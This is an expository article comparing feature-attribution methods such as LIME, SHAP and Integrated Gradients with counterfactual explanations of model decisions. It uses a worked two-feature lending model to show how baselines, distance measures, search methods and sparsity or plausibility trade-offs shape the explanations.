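# Counterfactual explanations and feature attribution: whether one is a kind of the other, and what changing an input explains

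## Two ways to explain a single prediction

Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation are two families of methods for explaining why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output for a single input. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. A counterfactual explanation shows a slightly changed version of the input for which the model would have made a different decision. Developers use these explanations to debug models, auditors use them to look for bias, and people subject to a decision use them to find out what counted against them.

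Researchers have mostly studied counterfactual explanations and feature attribution separately. Some still classify counterfactual explanations as a kind of feature attribution, and that view isn't obviously wrong.

### A score, a threshold and a boundary

Here, a model is a function that takes an input with a fixed list of features, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word, and computes a number, the output score f(x). The model's internal workings do not matter for this definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, defines a model broadly enough to include both a deep neural network and a collection of decision trees. The input space is the set of all inputs the function accepts, including inputs that could never occur. For example, a lending model will compute a score for a nineteen-year-old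 with forty years of employment.

To turn scores into decisions, a bank sets a threshold, approves every application whose score reaches it and refuses the rest. The resulting class, approved or refused, is the decision, F(x). Inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, and even a small change to an input changes the decision if it crosses that boundary.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a model small enough to check by hand. It has two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and it approves if

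$$0.45\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 \ge 0.5.$$

The model approves the input (1, 1), whose score of 0.55 is 0.05 above the threshold. The boundary is a straight line that cuts off one corner of the square of possible inputs, and the model approves only the inputs in that corner, which covers less than 3% of the square. Neither feature is enough for approval on its own, since even x1 at its maximum adds only 0.45 to the score.

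An attribution explains this approval by comparing (1, 1) with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the features measure. With (0, 0) as the baseline, whose score is 0, x1 gets 0.45 and x2 gets 0.10, and the two add up to 0.55. A counterfactual explanation of the same approval is another input: lower x1 to just under 0.889, leave x2 at 1, and the model refuses. (Lowering x2 alone also works, but it has to fall below 0.5.)

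If the bank lowers its threshold to 0.3, the attribution stays at 0.45 and 0.10, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The counterfactual changes a lot, since x1 now has to fall below 0.444 before the model refuses.

### How a method arrives at feature scores

In a linear model, anyone can work out the scores from the weights. For other models, researchers have proposed dozens of methods, three of which come up often.

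LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model near the input with a simpler one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off at random, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image. They run the model on every copy, give the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fit a linear model with only a handful of features to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the feature scores. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME gave high scores to words like "Posting" and "Host". The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism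 class.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier uses of them in machine learning under one scheme, SHAP. Start with every feature at its baseline value. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output moves at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its movements over all possible orders:

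$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d features, S is the set of features already switched just before feature i switches, and v(S) is the output at that point. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the two-feature model, x1 adds 0.45 to the score whether it switches first or second, so averaging over the orders changes nothing. Averaging matters when one feature's effect depends on another, as it does if we explain the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, instead of the score. Starting from (0, 0), neither feature reaches the threshold alone, so whichever switches second gets all the credit. Each feature therefore averages one half, even though one has four and a half times the weight of the other.

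Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Their example is a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and a method that looked no further would give x no credit for an output that x plainly produced. So they move along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, average the gradient on the way, and multiply by the distance each feature has travelled:

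$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. In the two-feature model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the scores are again 0.45 and 0.10. Integrated Gradients agrees with Shapley values only in simple cases. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

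### Completeness and the choice of baseline

What Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have in common is completeness: the feature scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline,

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Game theorists call the same property efficiency. Shapley values have it because in every order the switches lead from the baseline to the input, so the movements must sum to the total. Integrated Gradients has it by the fundamental theorem of calculus. LIME weights the copies by a rule of thumb, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so it does not guarantee the property.

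*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness grounds the size and sign of the scores. A score of 0.10 then means 0.10 units of output, and a negative score means that the feature lowered the output. But completeness fixes only the total. In the two-feature model, scores of 0.55 and 0 would also satisfy it, so a method needs further requirements to determine each feature's score. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning scores is complete, gives absent features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes but the feature contributes at least as much as before.

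That theorem assumes a rule for what "absent" means, and there is more than one such rule. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the versions in use give very different scores, and that some give credit to features the model doesn't use. They conclude that the uniqueness result therefore gives no reason to trust any one version. They propose Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features from a single baseline, as in the calculation above.

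Someone still has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For images, they use a black picture. Zero represents absence less naturally in a table of personal data, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zeros baseline can produce odd scores even in a linear model, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Nobody has a height of zero, and either gender could be coded as 0. An average person is a less arbitrary baseline. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is then its weight times the difference between its value and the average.

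The table gives the scores for the input (1, 1) under different choices. Mothilal and colleagues computed the last three rows; the others follow from the formulas.

| What the scores explain | Method | Baseline or background data | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output score | Shapley or Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Output score | Shapley or Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.225 | 0.05 |
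| Decision | Shapley | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decision | SHAP | median of the data | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Decision | SHAP | training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Decision | LIME | altered copies of the input | 0.34 | 0.07 |

In the row with 1.0 and 0.0, x1 gets all the credit in either order. Raising x1 to 1 with x2 at its median, about 0.5, just reaches the threshold, while raising x2 with x1 at its median falls well short of it. Integrated Gradients has no row for the decision because the method needs a function without jumps, and the decision jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. The gradient along the path is zero, so both features would get an attribution of zero and completeness would fail.

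### The counterfactual proposal

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning from a legal argument. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) addressed the dispute over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have automated decisions explained. They held that the regulation contains no such binding right. They also thought the dispute had overlooked that an explanation can help a person without describing how the model works inside. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time.

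In their example, a bank has turned down an applicant because of an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation continues, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The general form lists some variables with their actual values, gives other values for them, and states the score the model would have returned with those values and everything else constant. Ideally the new values are as close as possible to the old ones. For the two-feature model, an explanation might be that the model approved because x1 was 1, and that it would have refused if x1 had been 0.88 and x2 the same. Finding the new values is an optimisation problem, and its answer depends on how one measures closeness.

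The pattern comes from the philosophy of knowledge, where one proposed condition for knowing something is that you would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to say that q explains a person's belief in p when the person would stop believing p if q were false, whether or not q is actually related to p. Similarly, the loan sentence describes what the model's output depends on, and it can be true even if income has no effect on whether people repay.

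They placed their proposal outside the existing classifications of explanations. They thought most of these classifications covered attempts to convey a model's internal logic or to approximate it with a simpler model, as LIME does. The closest earlier work they found was by David Martens and Foster Provost, who looked for words to remove from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult". That method could not easily handle continuous quantities such as income, or the addition of words.

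Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual provides little information. It may involve a fact that the person cannot change, so they suggest offering several. It may also leave out a feature that matters. In their tests on law-school data, the counterfactuals changed the race of black students, which showed that the model's treatment of those students depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

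Authors disagree about whether a counterfactual answers a "why" question. Wachter and colleagues listed understanding why a decision was reached as one of its purposes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers with algorithms for generating counterfactuals, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) say that a counterfactual does not explicitly answer "why" but suggests how to get the desired outcome. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) phrase the question as "what would need to change for the decision to be different?", which is compatible with both views.

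### What depends on the classification

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* that counterfactual explanation belongs to the feature attribution family. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2026), whose method *GradCFA* combines the two, call them separate paradigms with distinct roles. Sarpong and Commey leave counterfactuals out of their definition of attribution. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters what "attribution" covers because researchers prove theorems about attributions and design tests for them.

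Recourse is a change that an affected person can make to obtain a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models no attribution method can both point every user towards such a change, where one is within reach, and avoid sudden jumps in its scores when the input changes slightly. The paper also applies the theorem to counterfactuals, by subtracting the original input from the counterfactual. The difference is the displacement, a vector with one number per feature, which is the same form as an attribution. In the two-feature model it is a little more than 0.111 downwards for x1 and 0 for x2. If the displacement is accepted as an attribution, the impossibility result applies to it. But it need not satisfy completeness, because nothing in its construction makes its entries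 add up to a difference in output.

The usual tests also differ. To check an attribution, researchers may alter the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the output falls, or add up the scores and compare the total with the output. Verma and colleagues say a counterfactual should be valid (it flips the decision), sparse (it changes few features) and plausible (it resembles real data). One can ask whether the input (0.88, 1) resembles real applicants, but not whether the scores 0.45 and 0.10 do, because they are not an input.

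Someone who has one kind of explanation may still need the other. In a linear model, the scores, the baseline and the threshold are enough to work out a counterfactual, but in more flexible models they are not. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that if an attribution method is complete and linear, a user cannot infer from its scores how the output behaves when one feature changes a little, for instance whether it rises or falls. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley are both complete and linear. A counterfactual cannot replace an attribution either. The instruction to lower x1 to 0.88 leaves out x2, which supplies 0.10 of a score that clears the threshold by only 0.05.

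## Finding the smallest input change that flips a prediction

Lowering x1 to 0.88 is one of many ways to change the two-feature model's prediction to a refusal. To find the closest refused input, a developer must first choose what may change and how to measure closeness. Those choices can determine which features appear in the explanation.

### What may change, and by how much

With two classes, the target is the other class. With more than two, the developer has to choose a target, because the closest input usually differs from class to class. The target can also be a score. Wachter and colleagues asked what changes would give a law student an average predicted grade, and what changes would bring a patient's predicted risk of diabetes to 0.5.

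The search also needs limits on which features can change. An applicant cannot become ten years younger, for example, so Verma and colleagues search only within a set A of permitted inputs. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduces DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a method that lets the user list the features that may change or set a range for each one, such as an income of at most 200,000.

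Such limits affect the answer even though the model stays the same. Suppose x1 may fall by no more than 0.05. That lowers the score by 0.0225, but the score has to drop by 0.05, so x2 has to fall by 0.275 to make up the rest.

Limits also keep the values meaningful. The law-school data code race as 0 or 1, but when Wachter and colleagues searched without limits, they got race values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. They then ran the search twice, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. For the diabetes data, they kept every feature within the range seen in training. Neither method accounts for correlated features, such as education and age.

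### From a condition to a loss

Write x for the original input, c for the counterfactual, d for the distance between them and y for the wanted outcome. The problem in its constrained form is

$$\min_{c \in A} \; d(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(c) = y.$$

Of all permitted inputs that get the wanted decision, take the nearest. Gradient methods can't use this form directly, because a decision that is flat between jumps gives the search no direction. Wachter and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty on the output score:

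$$\min_{c} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(c) - y\bigr)^2 + d(x, c)$$

Here y is a target score. The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the counterfactual's score equals the target. The distance term penalises changes to the input. A larger λ allows a larger change to the input in order to narrow the gap between the score and the target, and maximising over λ weights any remaining gap as heavily as necessary. In practice, one minimises with a modest λ, raises it, and repeats until the score is close enough.

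The two-feature model shows why λ has to rise. Suppose the target is 0.49, just below the threshold, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes. For any λ above about 19, the loss is smallest when lowering x1 has brought the score to 1/(0.9λ) above the target. At λ = 100 the score is 0.501, so the model still approves. At λ = 200 it is 0.496, so the model refuses, and x1 has fallen by 0.121. With a target of exactly 0.5, the score would stay slightly above the threshold at every λ. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the decision has flipped, so the developer has to run the model on the changed input to check.

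The squared penalty has another drawback when the score is a probability and the target is 1. A counterfactual with a score of 0.8 is already on the right side of a threshold of 0.5, yet the penalty keeps pushing it towards 1, which means larger changes than the person needs. DiCE uses a hinge loss instead:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - z \cdot \mathrm{logit}(f(c))\bigr)$$

The logit is the model's raw output before it is converted into a probability, and z is 1 if the wanted class is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The penalty is zero once the probability of the wanted class passes about 0.73. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan report that other losses pushed features such as income to their maximum values, and that this loss avoided the problem.

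### The distance picks the feature

In the two-feature model, the score at (1, 1) has to fall by 0.05. The distance measure determines how much of that fall comes from each feature. The table gives the point where the score reaches the threshold, so a refusal requires a slightly larger change.

| Distance to minimise | Fall in x1 | Fall in x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.111 | 0 |
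| Euclidean (straight-line) distance | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Largest single change | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Sum of absolute changes, a unit of x1 costing five times a unit of x2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Lowering x1 by one unit lowers the score by 0.45, while lowering x2 by one unit lowers it by only 0.10. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, the smallest change that flips the prediction therefore lowers x1 alone. If changes to x1 count five times as much towards the distance, lowering x1 alone takes a distance of 5 × 0.111 = 0.556 and lowering x2 alone takes 0.5, so the smallest change lowers x2 instead. The switch happens when changes to x1 count 4.5 times as much as changes to x2, which is the ratio of the model's weights. For any linear model, the smallest change under this kind of distance uses the feature with the largest weight relative to how much its changes count, and alters another feature only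 when the first reaches its limit. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also note that a counterfactual for this model may lower either feature, depending on the loss.

Euclidean distance behaves differently because it squares the changes, which makes one large change dearer than several small ones. For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the exact answer takes three lines. Let g be the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold, and let δ = c − x be the displacement. To reach the boundary, δ must satisfy

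$$w \cdot \delta = -g.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·δ is at most ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, so the displacement can't be shorter than |g| / ‖w‖. It attains that length only when it points along w, which gives

$$\delta = -\frac{g}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The displacement is proportional to the weights, so every feature with a nonzero weight changes. In the example, g is 0.05 and ‖w‖² is 0.45² + 0.1² = 0.2125, so the two features fall by 0.106 and 0.024, the same 4.5 to 1 ratio as the weights. The straight-line distance is 0.1085, about 2% shorter than the 0.1111 needed when changing x1 alone, but the explanation names two features instead of one.

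Unless features are scaled, the smallest change depends on their units. If a bank records income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, the same raise counts as a distance a thousand times shorter. Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would lower a law student's predicted grade to the average. The student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48. With unscaled squared Euclidean distance, the answer was an exam score of 45.9 and a grade-point average of −1.6. Grade points span a much smaller range than exam points, so even a change that was large for a grade-point average added little to the distance. After scaling each feature by its spread in the data, the answer was an exam score of 33.1 and a grade-point average of 3.5. A third distance left the grade-point average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

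That third distance is the one they recommend as a starting point:

$$d(x, c) = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - c_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of a feature's values from their own median. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person, and a few extreme values barely affect the MAD. Minimizing absolute rather than squared changes also tends to leave most features unchanged. But how much a feature varies across people is a poor guide to how hard it is for one person to change it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan faced this problem with categorical features such as education level. They used a distance of 1 for any change of category and 0 for none, although they noted that getting a new degree is harder than making most other changes.

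### Searching

If the model is differentiable, such as a neural network, the search can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input while the model's weights stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser, and found that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well. The loss can have several low points, so they restarted the search from different random inputs and kept the best result.

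For models that give no gradient, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) lists numerical methods that use only the model's outputs. One of them, Growing Spheres, samples points in ever wider shells around the input until it finds one that the model classifies differently. DiCE also has a sampling version. Sampling works on any model, but it isn't guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual, or any at all.

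A simpler approach is to search the existing data for the nearest real example that gets the wanted decision. This example is valid as long as the model itself, and not just the record's label, gives that decision, and it is realistic because it occurred. But it may be far from the original input, and two real people usually differ in far more features than would need to change to flip the decision.

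The search can be exact for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests such as "is income above 30,000?". Together the tests divide the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the decision is constant inside each box. A search can find the point in a box closest to the original input by moving each feature that lies outside the box's range to the nearer end of that range and leaving the others unchanged. The closest counterfactual is the closest such point over all boxes with the wanted decision.

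The difficulty is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the ensemble. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) first convert the ensemble into a smaller set of boxes that gives exactly the same decisions. They then arrange these boxes in a tree-shaped index, where each branch stores a box enclosing all the boxes below it. If the enclosing box is farther from the input than the best counterfactual found so far, the search can skip the whole branch. They prove that this procedure always returns a closest counterfactual.

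They tested it on random forests of 100 trees with five datasets, generating 1,000 counterfactuals for each. On a diabetes dataset, OCEAN, the leading exact method before theirs, took almost 43,000 seconds because it solves a new optimisation problem for every input. Their method took 468 seconds to prepare the index and 32 seconds to answer. But on a breast-cancer dataset, preparing the index took 557 seconds, while OCEAN needed little more than one second per input, so OCEAN would be quicker for fewer than about 500 explanations.

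The same experiment measured how often approximate methods fail and how much farther than necessary they move the input. Feature Tweaking, which alters an input to change the outcome of individual trees without considering them all jointly, failed to find any counterfactual for 41% to 93% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. DiCE's sampling version failed for 1% to 17%, and on one dataset its counterfactuals were on average 4.8 times as far away as necessary. The choice of search method therefore matters for tree ensembles, although Wachter and colleagues remarked, based on small neural networks, that the optimiser hardly matters. LIRE, which searches only boxes containing training examples, always found a counterfactual, at 1.1 to 3.4 times the smallest distance. Khouna and colleagues count that extra distance as a loss, although part of it may be needed to stay where real data lie.

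### Many counterfactuals for one input

Even an exact search may not have a unique answer. If the distance weights a change in x1 exactly 4.5 times as heavily as an equal change in x2, every point on the boundary between (0.889, 1) and (1, 0.5) is equally close to (1, 1), and the distance gives no reason to name x1 rather than x2.

Ties like this are rare. Fokkema and colleagues show that with two classes, the inputs with more than one closest counterfactual form a set of measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be one of them. But inputs near a tie are also a problem. If a model approves applicants when a single feature lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the closest counterfactual for an applicant at 0.49 lies below 0.4, while for one at 0.51 it lies above 0.6. Two nearly identical applicants therefore get opposite explanations. Fokkema and colleagues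 note that in extreme cases every input could lie near a tie.

A prediction can have many valid counterfactuals, most of which are not the closest. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and observes that it's unclear which counterfactuals, or how many, to show. Keeping only the closest settles this by definition, but can discard useful ones. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a person may challenge a decision with a counterfactual that isn't the closest if it changes a feature the decision-maker had no right to use.

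Random restarts produce several counterfactuals by accident, and some may be duplicates. DiCE looks for a varied set on purpose. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k at once by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i), y\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}.$$

The yloss term is the hinge loss, averaged over the counterfactuals, and the next sum is their average distance from the original input. The determinant of K rewards variety. For two counterfactuals it equals 1 − s², where s = 1/(1 + d(c₁, c₂)), so if they are identical, s = 1 and the determinant is zero. In the two-feature model, if distance is the sum of absolute changes, (0.889, 1) and (1, 0.5) are 0.611 apart and give a determinant of 0.61. Two counterfactuals only 0.01 apart give 0.02. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan set λ₁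 to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a grid of values.

They compared DiCE with versions that lacked the determinant, on 500 test inputs from each of four datasets. When they asked for up to ten counterfactuals, nearly all of those from DiCE were valid and distinct. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, the other versions never produced more than six valid, distinct counterfactuals for any input. DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the original input, since a varied set has to cover a wider range of changes.

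In another test, they trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the original input and at most ten counterfactuals, as a stand-in for a person guessing how the model treats similar cases. It matched the model's decisions near the input about as accurately as LIME, which used 5,000 samples. This is good evidence that a few counterfactuals carry a lot of information about the nearby decision boundary, but weaker evidence about people, who may not generalise from examples as consistently as a nearest-neighbour rule.

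### Removing unnecessary changes

A valid counterfactual can include changes that don't affect the prediction. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a loan applicant whose counterfactual includes a change of gender that has no effect. The applicant would reasonably conclude that their gender had counted against them.

The simplest remedy is to return the changed features to their original values one at a time, running the model after each step. DiCE does this for numerical features that changed only slightly, and stops before the decision reverts. With many features, though, the result can depend on the order in which they are restored, and trying every combination becomes impractical.

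*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses Shapley values to decide which changes to keep. Its method, COLA, starts with counterfactuals that any other method has produced for a group of inputs. It uses optimal transport to match inputs with counterfactuals so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. It then computes Shapley values for each input, with the matched counterfactuals as the baseline. COLA makes only a limited number of changes, chosen at random with probabilities proportional to the size of the Shapley values.

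In the two-feature model, suppose the nearest real example with a refusal is (0.7, 0.9), whose score is 0.405. With that as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0.135 for x1 and 0.01 for x2, which add up to the 0.145 difference in score. Keeping only the change in x1 gives (0.7, 1), with a score of 0.415, and the prediction is still a refusal, so the change in x2 was unnecessary. Most of the change in x1 was also unnecessary, because x1 only needed to fall to 0.889, but COLA selects among the proposed changes and doesn't shrink them.

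The experiments used four datasets, twelve types of model and five methods for generating counterfactuals. The table shows the average number of features changed per input. The original counts are calculated from the percentages in You et al.

| Dataset | Features | Changed originally | Changed for full effect | Changed for 80% of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 9 | about 7 | 3.13 (45%) | 1.70 (24%) |
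| Hotel Bookings | 29 | about 17 | 4.44 (26%) | 2.50 (15%) |
| COMPAS | 15 | about 8 | 2.45 (30%) | 1.25 (15%) |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 23 | about 17 | 7.75 (45%) | 2.35 (13%) |

Full effect means the model's outputs for the group match those for the original counterfactuals. At 80%, a fifth of the gap remains and some people may still be on the wrong side of the threshold, so the full-effect column matters more for individual explanations. Only the version with optimal transport reached full effect in this comparison. Shapley values with the training data as background did not reach it on any of the four datasets, which suggests the baseline has to be close to the counterfactual for the scores to identify the right changes.

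Finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, so COLA isn't guaranteed to find the minimum. You et al. could compute the true optimum only for the German Credit dataset. There, COLA came close to it with counterfactuals from DiCE, but a gap remained with counterfactuals taken from the nearest real examples.

### Sparse or plausible

Pruning can undo the main advantage of starting from a real example. Suppose a refused applicant is 25 with three years of employment, and the nearest approved applicant is 45 with twenty. If the prediction depends mainly on employment, pruning keeps the change in employment and drops the change in age, which produces a 25-year-old who has worked for twenty years.

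The conflict appears in the two-feature model when the features are related. If x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, the sparse counterfactual (0.889, 1) matches no real person. The nearest realistic one is about (0.909, 0.909), which changes both features instead of one, by a total of 0.182 instead of 0.111.

Verma and colleagues describe how researchers dealt with this by adding two penalties to the original loss, one for the number or size of the changes and one for distance from the training data. To measure that distance, *ACE* (2025) uses the Local Outlier Factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, fits a model of the data distribution and computes how likely each counterfactual is under it. For images, developers often use a generator to keep the changes realistic.

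Someone still has to decide how much each goal counts. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) multiplies scores for validity, closeness, plausibility and sparsity, each raised to a power between 0 and 1 that the user sets. A power of 0 switches that goal off. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) says that weighted combinations are sensitive to tuning, and describes the conflict between closeness and plausibility as the least resolved part of the field. Khouna and colleagues' method can avoid a weight by removing implausible boxes before the search, but this requires a cut-off for implausibility.

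More plausibility isn't always better. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, shows that focusing narrowly on plausibility can lead people to trust untrustworthy models. If a model would also reverse its decision for an absurd input, a search restricted to sensible inputs will never reveal that. A developer checking the model needs to see the absurd input, even though it is of little use to an applicant deciding what to do next.

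## Reading feature scores off a counterfactual

A counterfactual shows which features to change and what to change them to, but it doesn't rank them by importance. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, give the example of a person whose credit-card application would have succeeded if they had been 28 instead of 20 and had a salary of $4,000 instead of $1,200. The applicant can't tell from this which change contributed more to the different outcome.

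One can rank the features by how far each moved, how often each changes across several counterfactuals, or the share of the change in output assigned to each. These methods give conflicting scores even on the two-feature model.

### Three scores for one counterfactual

For the approved input (1, 1), the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance lies just past (0.894, 0.976). Its displacement, c − x, is −0.106 for x1 and −0.024 for x2, a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

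The change frequency of a feature is the share of counterfactuals for the same input in which its value differs from the original. For K counterfactuals,

$$\Psi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\bigl[c^{(j)}_i \neq x_i\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the values differ and 0 if they don't. Here there is one counterfactual and both features changed, so both score 1.

A feature's contribution is its share of the difference in output score f between the input x and the counterfactual c. It is a Shapley value with the counterfactual as the baseline, so v(S) in the Shapley formula is the output score when the features in S have their original values and all others have their counterfactual values. By completeness, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(c).

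In a linear model, the order of switching doesn't matter, and each feature's contribution is its weight times the distance it moved. For x1 that is 0.45 × 0.1059 = 0.0476, and for x2 it is 0.10 × 0.0235 = 0.0024. The two contributions add up to the 0.05 drop in the score, and x1's is about 20 times x2's.

That ratio is 4.5 squared because x1's weight, which is 4.5 times as large, affects the result twice. In the search, x1 moved 4.5 times as far, and each unit of that movement lowered the score 4.5 times as much.

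The table adds three other counterfactuals for the same approval from the previous section. Each cell gives x1 first and x2 second.

| Counterfactual | Displacement | Change frequency | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest by straight-line distance, (0.894, 0.976) | −0.106, −0.024 | 1, 1 | 0.0476, 0.0024 |
| Closest by sum of absolute changes, (0.889, 1) | −0.111, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.05, 0 |
| Closest when x1 costs five times as much, (1, 0.5) | 0, −0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.05 |
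| Nearest real example, (0.7, 0.9) | −0.3, −0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.135, 0.01 |

A feature that the counterfactual leaves unchanged scores zero in every column, even if the model depends on it, as it does on x2 in the second row.

### Distance moved is not importance

The largest change in the table is the decrease of 0.5 in x2, but it lowered the score by no more than a decrease of 0.111 in x1 did. The change had to be large because x2 has so little effect on the score per unit. When only one feature is changed, a weaker feature has to change more for the input to cross the boundary.

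Displacements also depend on units. Suppose the bank records x1 as a percentage and keeps the same counterfactual. The displacement of x1 becomes −10.6, which is 450 times that of x2. The contributions don't change, because the weight of x1 falls by the same factor of 100. Dividing each displacement by the feature's spread in the data removes the units, but the result still doesn't show how the model responds. If the counterfactual is a real person who happens to be twenty years older, age can have a large displacement even when the model ignores it. Its contribution is then zero, because changing age never changes the score.

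Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, tested the difference on images of handwritten digits. They took an image of a 1 and an image of a 7 that differed noticeably in 109 pixels, and copied those pixels one at a time from the 7 into the 1. They did this in different orders and recorded the classifier's probability that the image was a 7. When they started with the pixels whose brightness differed most, the probability reached 0.5 after 14 pixels and 0.9 after 21. With orders based on Shapley-type contributions, it reached 0.5 after 4 or 5 pixels and 0.9 after 6 or 7.

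All the orderings used the same pixels and the same endpoint, so the gap must come from the ranking. However, this result is for only one pair of images. Displacement was still useful, because averaged over the whole run, it kept the probability of a 7 much higher than random orderings did.

### Counting how often a feature changes

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues proposed scoring a feature by how often it changes in counterfactuals, reasoning that a feature that changes more often must be important. They generate sets of one to eight counterfactuals for an input and average the frequencies over the sets. *FLEX* (2025) applies the same count to whole datasets and to regions within them, and presents the link between frequency and importance as a hypothesis.

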